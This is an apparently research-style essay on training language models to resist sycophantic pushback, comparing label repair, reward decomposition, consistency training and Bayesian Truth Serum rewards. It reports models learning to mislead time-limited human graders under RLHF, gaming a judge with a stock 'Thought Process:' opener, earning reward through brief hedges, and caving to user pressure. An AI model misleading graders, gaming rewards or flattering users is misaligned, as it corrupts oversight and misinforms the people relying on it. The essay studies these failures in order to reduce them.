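The labels discussed so far were fixed before the model replied. When a grader assigns the label after reading the reply, the model can influence the label. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to approve wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

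Later work has found similar weaknesses in automatic graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that tended to accept replies that began with a standard introduction to a chain of reasoning. When another model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another case, a judge working without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A grader's error rate can therefore change during training, so developers can't just measure it once beforehand and correct for it.

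Pushback training makes this problem worse because the model practices defending its answers. A fluent defense of a wrong dose may convince a pharmacist who has three minutes to grade each reply, and rewarding that defense would make similar ones more common. Developers can reduce this risk by having the pharmacist decide on the right dose before seeing the model's argument, but that doesn't help if the pharmacist and the model learned the same outdated dose.

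### Repairing or discounting doubtful labels

The most direct remedy is to have experts recheck disputed labels. Zhu and Kang did this for 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query. One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it, and they corrected 372 labels. Five base models scored 5% to 12% lower when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones. But reviewers can run a database query to see whether it works, which they can't do with a diagnosis.

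Which labels the experts review also matters. If they check every item where the model disagrees with the label, they will review 31 of the 100 items in the invented example and find the 4 on which the model was right. They will miss the 6 errors that the model and the label share. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the model is still defending an error on 6 of the 73 items where it earns the reward for holding its answer (8.2%, down from 8.7%), and the training still penalizes 18% of true corrections.

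To find the shared errors, reviewers would have to check items on which the model and the label agree, where about one label in 12 is wrong. They could start with items where the simulated user's objection cites evidence newer than the label. For the peanut question, an objection citing the 2015 trial would give reviewers a reason to recheck the label, provided that the model playing the user had information about the trial.

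Developers can also drop items on which experts disagree, which removes many slips and unsettled questions. But requiring unanimity among Lyu and colleagues' physicians would have discarded almost half the data, including many of the difficult cases where a model most needs to learn when to hold its position and when to concede.

Dropping the items experts disagree on can increase the share of rewards that go to errors, since experts may all agree on an outdated rule. Suppose that in the invented example they agree on half of the right labels and on all 6 of the shared errors. The model would then be defending an error on 16% of the remaining items where holding its answer earns the reward, nearly twice the original share.

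Weighting items by agreement keeps more of the data. A label with a 3 to 0 vote could count fully and one with a 2 to 1 vote only a third as much. However, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence when the graders' errors are correlated. Suppose each of nine graders is right 80% of the time and both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand. If the graders were independent, a unanimous answer would be more than 99.99% likely to be right. If their nine votes provide only as much evidence as two independent votes, the probability is about 94%.

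Multiplying each question's rewards by the level of agreement could make no difference to training. Many reinforcement learning methods take several attempts at a question, subtract their average reward and divide by the spread of the rewards. The division cancels any weight that is the same for every attempt at a question. Cai and colleagues point out the same problem for their own corrections, so they apply them after this step.

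A fourth option is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. This could counteract RLVR's tendency to turn "I don't know" into confident answers, which Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In one comparison on factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left only 63. Accuracy on the questions both attempted stayed at about 17%. A version fine-tuned on reasoning examples left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't the only possible cause.

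A standard scoring rule has the model state a probability that its answer is right:

- Reward = 1 − (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question gets the highest average reward by stating 70% confidence. It could then respond to an objection that gives no reason by keeping its answer and lowering its confidence, which is often the best response.

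But the rule rewards the model for predicting the label, whether or not the label is true. On the peanut question, the model would earn almost 1.00 for defending the old advice with 95% confidence and only 0.75 for defending it with 50% confidence. Average calibration wouldn't reveal the problem. In the invented example, the model's first answers match the label on 69 items per 100 and are true on 67, so its confidence could look accurate overall even if the model were nearly certain of all 6 errors it shares with the labels. To detect those errors, developers would need evidence outside the answer key, such as later trials or confirmed diagnoses, which exist for only some of the questions.

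## Training without labels of truth

Even if developers recheck, drop or weight the labels, the reward still depends on someone's record of the right answer. They can avoid this by rewarding how a model changes its answer instead of whether the answer is true. If an assistant drops its warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin after the user only asks "Are you sure?", a program can detect the reversal by comparing the two replies, without medical knowledge. The user gave no reason for the change, so the model shouldn't have made it, whichever reply is correct.

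The same comparison works for questions about a disputed statute or the causes of the First World War, where no expert could supply a reliable label. It also avoids one risk of wrong labels, which is rewarding a model for giving up a right answer that a faulty key marks as wrong. However, it treats wrong answers the same way as right ones.

### Separating pressure from evidence

A model that ignored everything users said would pass a consistency test, so the reward also has to encourage it to respond to evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) do this with a method they call reward decomposition, which separates changing an answer because of pressure alone from giving the same answer whatever the evidence.

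They built their training data in four steps:

1. A language model writes a question, two opposite opinions on it and a passage of evidence for each. One question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One passage describes a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working and felt better, and the other cites estimates of a smaller workforce and a cost of $3 trillion a year.
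2. The model answers the question once with each passage, without any pressure. These two answers serve as anchors for the later replies.
3. A small classifier estimates how likely it is that the two anchors contradict each other. The researchers discard the question if this probability stays below 40% after five more attempts.
4. A simulated user endorses the first opinion, speaking as a student, then as an economist, then as a Nobel laureate who adds "Surely you agree?" Combining these three levels of pressure with the two passages gives six prompts.

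The final set has 800 questions, 200 each in math, physics, opinion and political science. The prompts that pair the Nobel laureate with the passage against basic income are the hardest, because the model has to follow the passage and resist the laureate.

The reward has five terms. In the formulas below, "implies" and "contradicts" are probabilities from the classifier, and the anchor is the answer the model gives when it has the same passage but is not under pressure.

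| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − (anchor contradicts reply) | Keep the reply from drifting under pressure |
| Context fidelity | Anchor implies reply | Make the reply follow the passage |
| Position consistency | (Anchor implies reply) − (anchor contradicts reply), only if the passage opposes the user | Rule out vague replies |
| Agreement penalty | 1 if the reply hedges, plus (user's opinion implies reply) | Discourage hedging and flattery |
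| Factual correctness | Anchor implies reply, only in math and physics | Keep factual answers stable |

Mohsin and colleagues combine the terms with fixed weights, written here as Greek letters:

- Math and physics: reward = α × correctness + β × fidelity + γ × resistance + ε × position − δ × agreement penalty
- Opinion and politics: reward = (α + γ) × resistance + β × fidelity + ε × position − δ × agreement penalty

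The next table applies the second formula to three replies to the Nobel laureate when the prompt includes the passage against basic income. The probabilities are invented, and every weight is 1.

| Reply | Anchor implies it | Anchor contradicts it | User's opinion implies it | Hedges | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes basic income, citing the cost | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.01 | No | 3.63 |
| Finds merit on both sides | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.70 |
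| Agrees with the laureate | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.90 | No | −1.71 |

None of the five terms compares the reply with an outside source. Even the factual correctness term compares it with the model's own anchor. If the model gets a physics question wrong without pressure, the term therefore rewards the same error under pressure.

The agreement penalty targets phrases such as "the evidence is mixed," which is sometimes the correct answer. This reward would push a model to take a side on the causes of the First World War, when a fair account of the dispute would serve the user better. The formula also penalizes a reply for agreeing with the user even when the passage supports the user.

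Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate its anchors, then GRPO compares four replies to each prompt and favors those with higher rewards. In an early run, the model learned to earn reward with brief hedges, so the researchers gave no reward to replies of fewer than 60 words.

### Which kinds of pressure the training covers

On 119 questions held out from training, the seven models Mohsin and colleagues tested kept their unpressured position in most replies even before training. Training raised the average from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. Some of the gain in the second stage made up for losses in the first. Under the strongest pressure on opinion questions, Llama-3.1-8B kept its position in 88.7% of replies before training, 74.1% after imitating its anchors and 95.2% after GRPO.

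It is less clear whether the models got better at using evidence. A score for faithfulness to the passage rose in all seven, but the researchers' own check casts doubt on what it measures. Artificial replies that always agreed with the user scored 0.75, while those that always followed the passage scored 0.001. The researchers treat a high score as a sign that the model is ignoring the passage when they describe the check, but as a sign of faithfulness when they report the main results.

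The test on SycophancyEval, an existing set of questions, avoids this problem and uses kinds of pressure that were absent from training. When a question suggested a wrong answer, the five models tested followed the suggestion 16 to 17 percentage points less often after training. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. All five models still followed the suggestion more than half the time.

On the SycophancyEval test, training reduced how often four models yielded to "Are you sure?", from 1.8–6.2% to 0.7–1.9%. Llama-3.1-8B never yielded, even before training. But in Ma and colleagues' study, where the user also named a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave up most of its right answers. SycophancyEval therefore seems too easy for us to learn much about pushback from it.

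On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal advice, training reduced excessive emotional validation and evasive advice by 11 to 18 points, but had no effect on framing or moral sycophancy. Framing sycophancy means accepting a doubtful assumption in the user's question, and moral sycophancy means siding with the user in a moral conflict. For example, a patient who asks how many days of ibuprofen are safe with warfarin has assumed that some number is safe, and learning to resist pushback from a Nobel laureate doesn't teach a model to question that assumption.

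Training also made little difference under emotional pressure. When users described years of commitment to an opinion, Llama-3.1-8B kept its position in 93.4% of replies before training and 93.1% afterward.

The results before training also qualify the earlier finding that reasoning models hold their positions longer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 drifted least under pressure on factual questions, but on opinion questions they scored 0.21 and 0.18 for hedging and agreement, while four general chat models scored 0.07 to 0.10. DeepSeek-Math, a math model, scored 0.16. Skill at checkable tasks therefore doesn't guarantee independence on opinions, although the score can't separate flattery from hedging. Training lowered the score to about 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 for Qwen3.

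All of this training mixed math and physics with opinion and politics. The results show that resistance can carry over from one kind of pressure to another, but they can't show whether training on math alone would have made the models firmer on politics.

### Answering as if the user had said nothing

Consistency training trains a model to answer a prompt that contains pressure as it would answer the same prompt without the pressure. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this method. Both start with a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and a copy of it in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer.

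In bias-augmented consistency training, researchers fine-tune the model to give the wrapped question the same answer it gave to the clean one. In activation consistency training, they adjust the model so that its internal state while reading the wrapped question matches its state while reading the clean one. The loss is the average squared difference between the two states, calculated only over the text that both prompts share at the end. This version doesn't train on any answers.

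The training questions came from two school science datasets and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The test used MMLU questions, with the user suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | Trained to match answers | Trained to match internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
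| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started highest, improved by 3 points at most. Without suggestions, accuracy on MMLU changed by no more than 2.5 points. Some resistance probably carried over to fields that the training questions didn't cover, but the scores are averages over all of MMLU's subjects, so they can't show how much any one field gained.

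Irpan and colleagues also found that training a model on its own fresh answers has an advantage over training it on fixed example answers, which can go out of date. When they fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they used its own fresh answers instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

The experiment didn't test pushback, because the user's suggestion arrived with the question. The suggestion was also always wrong, in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to ignore every suggestion would get a perfect score. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much. Writing suggestions that are always wrong requires an answer key, so the experiment did use labels, though not as training targets.

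### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Many replies to the same question can provide a training signal even if nobody knows the right answer. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy adapt the Bayesian Truth Serum, a 2004 method for encouraging honest answers in surveys. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

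Here the respondents are 64 replies from one model to the same prompt. Each reply's reward is the sum of two scores, using natural logarithms:

- Information score = log(actual share giving this answer ÷ share the group predicted for it)
- Prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × log(share this reply predicted ÷ actual share)

The group's predicted share is a geometric mean of the individual predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

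Suppose a user claims that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Six of ten replies say "unsafe," and four follow the user and say "safe." The table shows the rewards if every reply predicts 60% "safe" and if every reply predicts 20% "safe."

| | Group predicts 60% "safe" | Group predicts 20% "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Information score for "unsafe" | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Information score for "safe" | −0.41 | 0.69 |
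| Prediction score for every reply | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Total reward for "unsafe" | 0.32 | −0.39 |
| Total reward for "safe" | −0.49 | 0.59 |

The honest answer gets the higher reward when fewer replies follow the user than the group predicted, but the sycophantic answer gets it when more do. The method therefore depends on accurate predictions, which the prediction score encourages.

The theory assumes that each reply starts from a private view that is also evidence about the other replies. If that view leans toward "unsafe", the expected share of "unsafe" answers is higher than the rest of the group predicts, which makes "unsafe" a good answer to give. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest answer scores higher on average than a sycophantic one in a large enough group, but they don't prove that training will make the model honest.

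SmolLM3-3B was trained on 800 true-or-false questions about general knowledge, science, math, health and other topics, each with a user's opinion attached. On 100 held-out questions, the share of answers that changed when the opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Using labels to reward correct answers reduced the share that changed by 18 points, compared with 19 points without labels.

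The result was much weaker on other models. Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B showed no clear change on the true-or-false test. Phi-3-mini improved, but the researchers had to use correct answers to choose which saved version to test, because later versions gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion.

In conversations with repeated pushback, which are closer to the warfarin example, all five models went longer before first changing their answer, and the increase was statistically clear for three. In two of the three kinds of conversation, however, a model could score well by repeating the same answer regardless of what the user said.

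It isn't clear why the method works. Rewarding only the prediction score reduced changed answers by 14 points, even though that score doesn't depend on which answer a reply gives. Rewarding only the information score made the model collapse onto a single answer. The full method also used about 80 times as much computing as fine-tuning on labeled examples, which reduced changed answers to 1%. The full method therefore makes sense mainly where labels are unavailable, but the experiments used only questions that had labels.

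### What happens when the model's own answer is wrong

All three methods start from what the model already believes. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if those beliefs were wrong, their reward would preserve the error. In the earlier invented example, 33% of the rewards for keeping the unpressured answer would go to wrong answers, compared with 8.7% of the rewards for holding firm under the faulty answer key.

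*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* provides experimental evidence of a related danger. The researchers first made models sycophantic with the greatest-common-divisor problems described earlier, then tried seven forms of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Matching internal states, one of Irpan and colleagues' methods, raised it by an average of 18.8 points and reduced it in 2 of 20 runs. Matching answers raised it by an average of 10 points, but the results varied enough that this could be chance.

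The two studies reached opposite results because their models started in different states. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered well when the prompt contained no pressure, so their own answers made good training targets. The models in the later study had already learned to be sycophantic, and the answers they produced as training targets were often sycophantic too.

That explanation suggests the danger is smaller for models already trained as assistants. On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the assistant versions. The form of training also mattered. Training a model on one ordinary answer to each prompt left sycophancy almost unchanged, while having it revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8 points.

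These experiments show that consistency training can strengthen a bad habit, which is slightly different from preserving a false belief about peanuts. When a user writes only "Are you sure?", keeping a wrong answer does no extra harm, and not changing answers also prevents the model from abandoning right ones.

Resistance to pushback becomes a problem when the user's message contains information. Mohsin and colleagues define resistance as responding exactly as if the user had applied no pressure. A model that fully met this definition would be equally confident before and after an objection, even in fields where an objection should lower its confidence. The definition also counts an expert's opinion as pressure, although a cardiologist's opinion is some evidence about a drug. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is real, since making models defer less to users also made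 them less likely to accept corrections from experts.

### Whether an evidence term solves the problem

Reward decomposition partly answers this objection, because its anchor, the model's unpressured answer, changes with the evidence. If a model that still gives the outdated peanut advice reads a summary of the 2015 trial in the prompt, its unpressured answer should change. The model then earns the reward for following the trial even when a user insists on the old advice, whereas training on an outdated answer key would have penalized that response. This works even if the model didn't know the truth beforehand, as long as it can draw the right conclusion from the evidence.

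Mohsin and colleagues, however, instructed the model to treat the supplied passage as its primary evidence, so it didn't have to judge whether that evidence was good. The two passages for each question supported opposite conclusions, including in math and physics, where at least one of the two conclusions is usually false. The model therefore received a full reward for adopting a false conclusion if the passage supported it. It could have learned to weigh evidence, or simply to accept whatever document it was given.

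Outside the experiment, if users bring documents that contradict the model's answers, believing all of them improves accuracy only when more than half lead to the right answer. The evidence term can't teach a model to tell good documents from bad ones, because the anchor depends on the model's existing judgment. If the model accepts a forged prescription when nobody is pressing it, training rewards it for accepting the forgery under pressure too. The method could still help a model whose unpressured judgment is sound, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which often dismissed a forgery at first and gave in later.

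Real messages also mix pressure with evidence. A patient might write, "My cardiologist says a few days of ibuprofen is fine because my warfarin dose is low." To create the unpressured version, a developer has to decide what to remove. Deleting the whole sentence also removes the dose, which may be relevant, while leaving it in keeps the appeal to authority. Deleting only the mention of the cardiologist ignores what a specialist knows about the patient. Each choice produces a different anchor and can change whether training rewards the model for conceding.

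A direct test would give a model sound and flawed evidence in the same format and check whether it concedes only to the sound evidence. None of the three studies did this. A developer could create the flawed versions by altering real trial reports, and would then have labels for the evidence without needing an expert to grade each reply. But if only someone who knew the original trial could spot the alteration, the model would need that knowledge too.
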